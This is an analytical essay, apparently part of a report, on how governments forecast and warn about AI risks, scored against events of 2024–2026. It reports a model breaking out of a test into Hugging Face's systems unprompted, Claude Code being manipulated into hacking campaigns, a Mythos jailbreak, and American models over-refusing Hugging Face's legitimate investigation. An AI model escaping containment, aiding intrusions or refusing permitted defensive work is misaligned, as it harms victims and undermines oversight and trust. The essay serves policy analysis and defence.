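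Fabricated evidence could also mislead analysts. In July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool that generated false satellite images, and within a day people were sharing pictures of invented fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. An agency with its own satellites can check such a picture quickly, but a newspaper or a small government may not be able to.

### Economic rivalry

American and Chinese officials describe their competition over AI in opposite terms. The U.S. Intelligence Community treats the rapid progress of other powers as a challenge to American competitiveness, and domestic chip production as a priority for both the United States and China. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government objected to countries that form exclusive groups to hold others back or disrupt the AI supply chain, plainly referring to American export controls. The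 American agencies mentioned the initiative in 2024 only as an attempt to win support for China's vision of AI governance.

Each side's public documents therefore leave out part of the problem. The Annual Threat Assessment covers threats to the United States, so it has reason to discuss China's view of American policy only when that helps predict what China may do next. It does this well for missile defense, where the agencies explain that Chinese officials probably fear American defenses would make the United States more willing to attack. The agencies offer no similar analysis of how China might react if it thought an American company was close to AGI.

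Sources outside the ATA have better figures for the contest. The Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that Chinese frontier models were closing the performance gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put that gap at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. These comparisons have the same limits as the estimates of China's lag in months.

### Loss of control

By late 2026, few governments had written much about the risk of AI escaping human control. The plainest statement from a Western intelligence chief was in an October 2025 speech by Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5. He said his organisation needed to consider "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He added that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film, but that AI could cause harm without ever intending to. An assessment that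 starts from an adversary's intent could miss such a danger.

In the first version of its framework, published in September 2024, the Chinese standards committee listed a risk that AI could in future acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The framework gave no probability or date, and it is guidance for developers rather than an intelligence judgment, but it is more explicit than the American section of March 2026.

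The British paper of 2023 came closest to a balanced public forecast. It judged that, up to 2025, generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some. It also said that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge, and it expected the greatest harm in the digital world, from hacking, fraud and impersonation. The extortion campaign that Gabbard described fits this forecast well, because AI made an old crime quicker to commit against many victims.

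### The dispute over what the reports leave out

The journalist Ken Klippenstein thinks the agencies' modest wording shows good judgment, because he agrees with them that AI mainly magnifies existing threats. His view has considerable merit, since agencies lose credibility when they speculate, as they did over Iraq, and almost all the serious harm from AI on the public record has been of a familiar kind.

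Critics of that approach do not have to believe that a catastrophe is likely. Chorev and Predd, and the Canadian workshop on AI scenarios, had already argued for preparing for severe outcomes without first settling how likely they are. An annual report on the most direct threats will tend to exclude such dangers. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in any one year. Analysts could reasonably leave it out every time, yet the chance that it happens at least once in 20 years is:

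1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

The problem is worse if the yearly chance is rising, because last year's decision to leave the event out becomes this year's habit.

The critics have the better argument about the format, though not necessarily about the danger. The British paper of 2023 described AI mainly as an amplifier and warned of surprises on the same page. The American agencies could do the same by adding a short annex of unlikely but severe developments, with a definition, a rough probability and an indicator for each. They have published their disagreements on other subjects. In the 2024 edition, they explained which agencies thought COVID-19 had probably spread naturally, which suspected a laboratory, and why two were undecided. They have published nothing comparable on AI, although all 18 organizations are unlikely to agree about it.

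The agencies may have assessed AGI without publishing their judgments. The National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting", and there are ordinary reasons to keep judgments about AI there. A public estimate of a Chinese lab's progress could reveal a source inside the lab, and one of an American lab's progress could move its share price. Officials may also not want to alarm people or contradict the president.

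Silence is therefore very weak evidence. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a classified estimate on AGI exists. If it does, there might still be a 95% chance that the public report would leave it out, and if it doesn't, the report would certainly have nothing to mention. After reading a report that is silent on AGI, that person should put the chance at:

(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 1) ≈ 49%

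The numbers are invented, but the public report would have to be much more open about secret work before readers could infer anything from an omission. The omission still makes planning harder for hospitals, state governments, most allies and the public, who have only the published version, while members of the intelligence committees can ask for the classified one.

### What practitioners think

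The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national security officials about their beliefs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people, of whom 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Some 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Only about a fifth of those, or roughly 20 people, had worked in an intelligence agency, so the survey mostly covers people who read threat assessments rather than write them.

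The survey had more than 70 questions on timelines, warfare and policy, with optional sections for specialists in cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. When asked for a date, respondents gave an early, a central and a late estimate. The survey defined an AGI-like system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
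| When will AGI-like systems arrive? | Median 2032; 80% of respondents expect them by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half ranged from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents chose 10% or more; most chose less |
| How likely is extinction caused by AI within 50 years? | A majority chose less than 1% |

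The respondents' priorities differ from those in the 2026 ATA. When they ranked the top threats, 72% included deliberate misuse by adversaries, 51% included automated disinformation, which is missing from the ATA's AI section, and 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI. Their main worry about the battlefield was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can follow. Almost all (96%) wanted any decision to use nuclear weapons to stay with a person.

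They were far less sure that reliable warning signs would appear before an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical. About a quarter thought that operators would find it difficult or impossible to notice an AI agent exceeding its limits, step in, and restore safe behavior. Nearly half said the difficulty would depend entirely on how people had set up the system.

The figure for loss of control is ambiguous because "outside human control" could mean an agent that escapes control for a few hours or one that nobody can ever stop. Judging by their other answers, many respondents seem to have had something milder than a takeover in mind. If someone gave the median 33% for loss of control and a 3% chance of a catastrophe, at most about one loss of control in 11 would end in catastrophe, even if every catastrophe came from a loss of control. Newspapers that report "a one-in-three chance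 of losing control" without the lower figure would mislead readers.

In IST's survey, 61% of those who gave usable answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable put the risk at or above that level. The foreword describes this group as a majority of respondents, but it was about 34 of 56 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. Nine of the 34 had picked the same range for both answers, so their estimates could be slightly below their limits. Many of the other respondents declined to name an acceptable level of risk, which is a sensible response to a hard question and doesn't indicate that they were unconcerned.

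The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the project. It also campaigns on the subject, and organized the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST states that its authors alone are responsible for the analysis. Two of the four work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which has a good record of reporting when forecasts turned out wrong. The funding is a good reason to read the survey questions closely, but it isn't enough to dismiss the answers.

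Recruitment is a bigger weakness. IST recruited through its professional networks and their referrals, so people already worried about AI, or interested in it, were more likely to take part. IST acknowledges this limit, but the foreword suggests that the sample was large enough to avoid bias in either direction. A larger sample doesn't correct this kind of bias. If worried officials are twice as likely to accept an invitation, they will be as overrepresented among 1,000 respondents as among 111. All the respondents were based in the United States, and the answer options always appeared in the same order, which can favor those near the top.

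Some respondents rejected the premise. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others thought companies defined the terms to attract investment. Another complained that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still".

The survey also closed six days before July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and others reported further incidents over the next few weeks. IST discusses these events alongside its results, but they can't have influenced the answers. A repeat survey would show whether the incidents changed respondents' views, especially if it replaced "outside human control" with a specific event, such as an AI system running for a week on computers that its developer cannot shut down.

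## From warning to action: AI-enabled hacking, 2024 to 2026

The public can check governments' forecasts about hacking more easily than those about any other danger from AI. The AI section of the 2026 ATA contains no official probability phrases, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has used them in dated forecasts since January 2024. Enough has happened since then to score many of those forecasts and see how governments responded.

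### How Britain's forecasts turned out

The NCSC published its first set of forecasts in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on January 24, 2024. They covered about two years. It published a second set in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on May 7, 2025. The table gives the main judgments, with percentages from the British probability scale.

| Date | Judgment | Phrase | Result by December 2026 |
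|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over two years | Almost certainly (95% or more) | Probably right, but nobody has an agreed count |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | They apparently didn't |
| January 2024 | Only attackers with good training data, expertise and resources will manage sophisticated uses | Highly likely (80–90%) | Half right |
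| May 2025 | The most significant development will be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws | Highly likely (80–90%) | Right |
| May 2025 | More states and other groups will get AI hacking tools | Highly likely (80–90%) | Right |
| May 2025 | AI will improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of threat | Highly likely (80–90%) | Mostly right |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defenses lag | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | Looks right, but hard to score |
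| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Depends on the definition |

The NCSC was good at predicting what attackers would use AI for, but it underestimated how soon they could hand most of the work to AI. In 2024 it also wrongly expected that training an AI on high-quality data would remain crucial for using it effectively in cyber operations. This was a reasonable view at the time, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. But models that were good at programming in general turned out to be good at hacking too, so attackers didn't need to train their own.

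Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how, in September 2025, a group tricked the company's Claude Code programming tool into trying to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had high confidence that it was a Chinese state-sponsored group, so the NCSC was right to expect a capable attacker, but the group used a commercial product that anyone could buy.

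Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The people chose the targets, so their 10–20% included some of the most important decisions. The AI sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have found secrets that were already public. Anthropic first reported that the AI made thousands of requests a second, but corrected this the next day to say that the rate was often several a second. The main figures still come only from Anthropic, which was describing the misuse of its own product.

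That campaign came four months after the NCSC judged "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" "unlikely to 2027". It didn't prove the forecast wrong, because people were still involved. The July 2026 accident at OpenAI came closer to doing so. The models that broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's network had no instructions to do so, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), which contains a letter from five Democratic senators. Whether the accident contradicts the forecast depends on whether the forecast covers attacks that nobody intended. The public record contains no clear case yet of a fully automated attack that somebody did intend. The accident is also the best candidate for a new kind of threat, which the NCSC had thought AI was unlikely to create.

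A 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so the NCSC's record depends heavily on how the event is defined. It also depends on whether "to" 2027 means to the beginning or the end of that year. But "unlikely" was a reasonable hedge, and an agency whose 30% forecasts never came true would be badly calibrated. NCSC analysts did worse in the next sentence, where they wrote that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop" without giving a probability. Anyone planning defenses from that sentence would have assumed that the supply of skilled hackers would continue to limit the number of serious attacks.

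Part of the difficulty was the pace of change. By February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had cut its estimate of how long AI's hacking ability takes to double from eight months to 4.7, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Over the almost 32 months from May 2025 to the end of 2027, ability would grow about 16-fold at the slower rate and about 110-fold at the faster one. The NCSC didn't publish the rate it had assumed. In 2024 its analysts said they were assuming no breakthrough in "transformative AI" and that this assumption needed regular review. The 2025 assessment contains only a general caution that "technical surprise is likely".

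### Mythos and the official tests

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. The company gave access to selected partners through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

Britain's AISI soon tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. Before April 2025, no model could solve any at that level. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company, which AISI later used to test Kimi K3. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and reached step 22 on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

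AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulated one was undefended. The model failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result showed little about its ability to attack the industrial part.

That limit lasted about a month. In mid-May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck. Completing "Cooling Tower", the industrial simulation, is better evidence of progress because no model had done it before. The April report was out of date by the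 time most governments had circulated it.

### What Senator Warner said about classified systems

On June 11, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate banking hearing that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Later that month, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing. Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said it had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

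A flaw can be useless to an attacker if another defense blocks access to it. The model may also have had help that a foreign hacker wouldn't have, such as the software's source code or a connection inside the network. Neither account gives the number of systems, the severity of the flaws, or what help the testers gave the model.

Warner and the official agree that the test took place and that Mythos quickly found flaws in important government systems, so an analyst should give those points the most weight. The claim of a near-total break-in deserves low confidence. Warner has access to secret briefings and little reason to invent one, but he was summarizing someone else's description of a technical result. The official may have known more, but was anonymous and had a reason to make the government's networks sound safe.

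Outside experts were cautious for different reasons. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly used other models for the same work. Their view fits the British results. Mythos led on the hardest tasks, but a less capable model can still find plenty of flaws in old software. In *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), advisers at the security research firm IANS recommended dividing up networks and improving detection immediately while planning longer-term upgrades, which is good advice whichever account of the test is right.

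### Eighteen days of restrictions

The day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and its limited version, Fable 5, which the company had just released widely. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the company disabled both models completely late that Friday. According to the senators' letter, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off Americans as well.

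The government didn't disclose its concern at the time but later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic didn't think the jailbreak justified the restrictions. On June 26 the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

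Officials had shown they could act within hours, but they had no tool more precise than a general ban. Executive Order 14409 had set up a voluntary review only ten days earlier, and the details of that review weren't ready until August.

The restrictions also hurt defenders, who lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. The senators argued that sudden bans would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that shares in one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the suspension, though other news may have contributed. They also gave a more direct example. After the July break-in, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model in its investigation because American models, whose safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, refused too many of its requests.

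The benefits are harder to judge because the government never published the evidence. Stopping the jailbreak was well worth 18 days of disruption if it would have given thousands of criminals the full abilities of Mythos, but the order did more harm than good if the jailbreak worked only in unusual cases. Any protection was temporary, because about five weeks after the order Moonshot released Kimi K3, which also completed the simulated attack on a company, and American export controls couldn't take that model off the market.

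### "The timeline is not years, it is months"

On June 22, while those restrictions were still in force, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Six officials signed it, two from the United States and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform both attack and defense, and they put the timeline at months rather than years.

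The agencies' warning was much vaguer than the news coverage, which made it sound like a forecast of major attacks that could overwhelm governments and businesses. The agencies didn't describe an attack, name a capability or model, or explain what the industry expected. They gave no probability and cited no evidence, although the British institute had already published its tests of Mythos. Near the end, they used almost the same phrase for a different point, that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in "months, not years". A reader could therefore take the timeframe to mean either when dangerous models would arrive or when a company should next review its plans.

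The statement is much better as a call to action. It asked boards and chief executives, who control budgets, to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security fixes faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, tighten control over who can access what, and rehearse their response to a break-in. The agencies admitted that none of this was new. These steps would help a company even if AI progress stopped, so it didn't need to believe the forecast to follow the advice.

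But a board that already had a list of overdue repairs got little help in deciding which to do first, by when, or at what cost. The request would have been more persuasive if the agencies had included one sentence of evidence. They could have written, for example, that an AI in a British test had completed an attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, and that criminals might have a similar model by the end of the year.

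By December, the warning about capabilities looked right. Kimi K3 appeared in July, the OpenAI accident became public the same month, and in October AI found decades-old flaws in PHP, which millions of websites use. The large, deliberate attacks described in the news coverage are harder to find. The best-documented serious events of those months were accidents, tests and flaws that needed urgent repair. Some attacks may have stayed secret, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Because the agencies hadn't predicted a specific event, they can't fairly claim success or be accused of failure on this point.

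### The encryption warnings

Late in the year, governments faced a different danger from AI. Encryption protects bank transfers, software updates and military messages with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster, could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption. Nobody has built one large enough, but governments are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such machines.

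An early sign had come on July 28. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview broke two challenge keys for HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the American standards body NIST was considering. The attack took a few hours on one server. A separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack the same scheme by another route. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so no deployed system was in danger.

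Mythos had also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES-128, a very widely used cipher. The attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and needs 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a quadrillion years to collect at a billion messages a second. The HAWK result mattered more for warning because it showed that AI could find practical weaknesses that human experts had missed.

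On November 30 Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of NIST's new standards. It had shared the results with outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) explained that the new quantum attack would need vastly more computing than the best known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The attack was important because of how the computing it needs grows as a system gets larger.

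An invented example shows how a much better method can still be useless. Suppose an old attack on a system of size n takes 2^n steps, and a new one takes 2^(5 × (log₂ n)²) steps:

| Size of system | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2^128 steps | 2^245 steps |
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^320 steps |
| 512 | 2^512 steps | 2^405 steps |

The new attack takes fewer steps at size 512, but no computer could carry out either attack. The discovery would still worry a cryptographer, because someone might reduce the 5 to a 2, and the new attack would then take only 2^98 steps at size 128. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expected improvements soon but didn't know whether they would make the standards easier to break. It advised organizations to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they could support, and design systems that could switch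 methods quickly. It also wanted NIST to approve alternatives based on different mathematics.

Britain's NCSC agreed that the research didn't threaten the new standards and told organizations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

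A second, more serious warning had come on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told the government about new discoveries affecting the security of some encryption already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA acted after the companies warned it privately.

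Many readers connected this with Anthropic's paper from two days earlier. On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was separate, new and valid, and that it affected other algorithms now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Britain had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

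The British endorsement adds some support for the claim, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which has its own cryptographers. But it isn't a second discovery, and Whitehouse didn't describe how anyone had checked the original one.

It may seem contradictory to see no immediate threat and yet demand immediate action. The explanation is that adversaries can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they are able to break the encryption. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that an organization is already late if:

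years the data must stay secret + years needed to change systems > years until someone can break the old encryption

Suppose a ministry's files must stay secret for 10 years and changing its systems will take four. If an adversary will be able to break the old encryption 12 years from now, the ministry is already two years late, because files it sends just before finishing the change will become readable two years before they stop being sensitive. A discovery that cuts the 12 years to eight makes the ministry six years late, even though the adversary can't read the files today.

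The December warning was more useful than the June one. The NSA named the networks it was most concerned about, listed methods for operators to find and remove, and offered larger versions of established systems as a stopgap where they couldn't upgrade yet. Agencies also already had deadlines under an order Trump signed in June, which requires them to protect their most important systems by 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures, and to finish everything by 2035.

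The weak point was the missing evidence, though there was a better reason to withhold it than in June, because publishing the discovery could help attackers before defenders were ready. The agencies could still have given a probability, such as the chance that a hostile state could use the discovery by 2030. Their wording is also ambiguous, since a threat that isn't "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few targets. Whitehouse was clearer, saying that he saw no immediate threat at all and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

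### Why leaders don't act on warnings

In his 1982 book *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that countries attacked by surprise had usually received some warning, and that the larger failure was often in their response. Leaders wait for more certainty, argue about what the evidence means, or hold back because mobilizing is expensive and might provoke the enemy, and it may be too late to prepare by the time they are sure.

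The history of AI-enabled hacking fits much of this argument. In January 2024, NCSC analysts judged it highly likely that AI would make it harder to fix known flaws before attackers used them. They made almost the same point more confidently in May 2025. When the Five Eyes agencies again asked organizations to install fixes faster in June 2026, anyone who read the warnings had known for 29 months that slow fixing was the most important weakness.

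The American government meanwhile reduced its own ability to respond. By June 2026, CISA had lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), and the administration had proposed further large cuts to its budget. Six days after that release, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, signed the Five Eyes statement urging executives to give their cyber leaders more resources. But by June 28, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had pledged to rehire 600 people, which Warner welcomed in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Secretary Mullin’s Pledge* (2026). Even if the pledge is kept, new staff will need time to become useful.

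Betts's argument fits less well in one respect, because his examples are mostly about governments that could order their own armies to mobilize. No minister can order every hospital, water company and small business to repair its computers within a week. Many of these organizations lack the staff or run equipment that they can't update without buying new machines. A warning without money may change very little for them, even if everyone believes it.

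### False alarms, and warnings that work

Leaders also have good reason to hesitate, because responding to false alarms is expensive. In May 1973 Israel called up troops because Egypt seemed about to attack. No attack came, and the head of military intelligence, who had thought war unlikely, gained credibility. In October he again thought war unlikely, and Israel didn't order a full mobilization until the morning of the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

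False security alerts take up attention, which can matter as much as the money lost in responding to them. For example, a hospital might get 12 urgent alerts a year and lose $200,000 in overtime and canceled appointments each time it responds. If one alert is real and ignoring it would cost $5 million, responding to all 12 costs less than half that, $2.4 million, so the alerts are worth having even though 11 are false.

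Suppose that tired staff respond to only 40% of the alerts and can't tell which one is real. They spend $960,000 and avoid $2 million of losses on average, so the net benefit falls from $2.6 million to about $1 million. An agency that issues every warning in the same urgent tone makes this fatigue more likely. The December warning was better in this respect because officials directed the urgent request at a limited set of networks and told ordinary people not to worry about their bank accounts.

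A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Before January 1, 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might read the year 2000 as 1900. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. Some countries that spent much less also had few problems, which gives that view some support, but those countries may have benefited from repairs that foreign software suppliers had already made.

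The same argument could arise over the Five Eyes statement. If 2027 passes without a major AI-driven attack, the agencies may say that companies listened, and critics may say that the threat was never serious. Analysts could prepare by recording now which organizations make the recommended changes, then comparing how often they are broken into with how often similar, unprepared organizations are. If both groups have few break-ins and few blocked attempts, the warning was probably exaggerated. If the unprepared group has many more break-ins, the warning was right and the preparations helped. The comparison would be imperfect because organizations that act on warnings are usually better run in other ways too.

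The encryption warning will be harder to judge. If everyone changes systems before an adversary can use the discovery, and the details stay secret, the public may never see evidence that the danger was real. The agencies should commit to publishing the discovery once the affected systems are out of use. This would let outsiders check the claim and might make people more willing to believe the next warning.

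### How fast each part moved

The dates from 2026 show how differently the parts of the system performed:

| Work | Step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Anthropic shares its lattice results, and cryptographers publish a first assessment | 14 days |
| Assessment | Anthropic announces Mythos, and British testers report on a newer version | About 5 weeks |
| Warning | Anthropic announces Mythos, and the Five Eyes agencies issue their statement | 11 weeks |
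| Decision | Commerce orders restrictions, and Anthropic disables its models | Hours |
| Decision | Commerce orders restrictions, then lifts them | 18 days |
| Decision | Trump orders a testing framework, and officials complete it | 2 months |
| Defense | Britain moves its highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption | About 4 more years |
| Defense | US agencies finish moving to post-quantum encryption | About 9 years from the June order |

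Although the steps differ in difficulty and their times aren't directly comparable, technical assessment was clearly not the slowest step in 2026. Testers and cryptographers produced useful results within weeks, partly because the companies gave them access. The government could also decide quickly when only one company had to comply. Defense was slow because it depended on thousands of organizations, each with its own budget and old equipment. If attackers' abilities double every 4.7 months, they would grow about 34-fold in two years, and two years is a short time to replace a hospital's machines.

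An agency can therefore gain only so much by warning a few weeks earlier, and would often do more good by reducing the number of people who have to act on the warning. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Whitehouse, and people whose devices update automatically will get better protection without doing anything. A few large suppliers made that possible. The hospitals and water companies that run old equipment have no such supplier, so they need money and engineers more than another statement.
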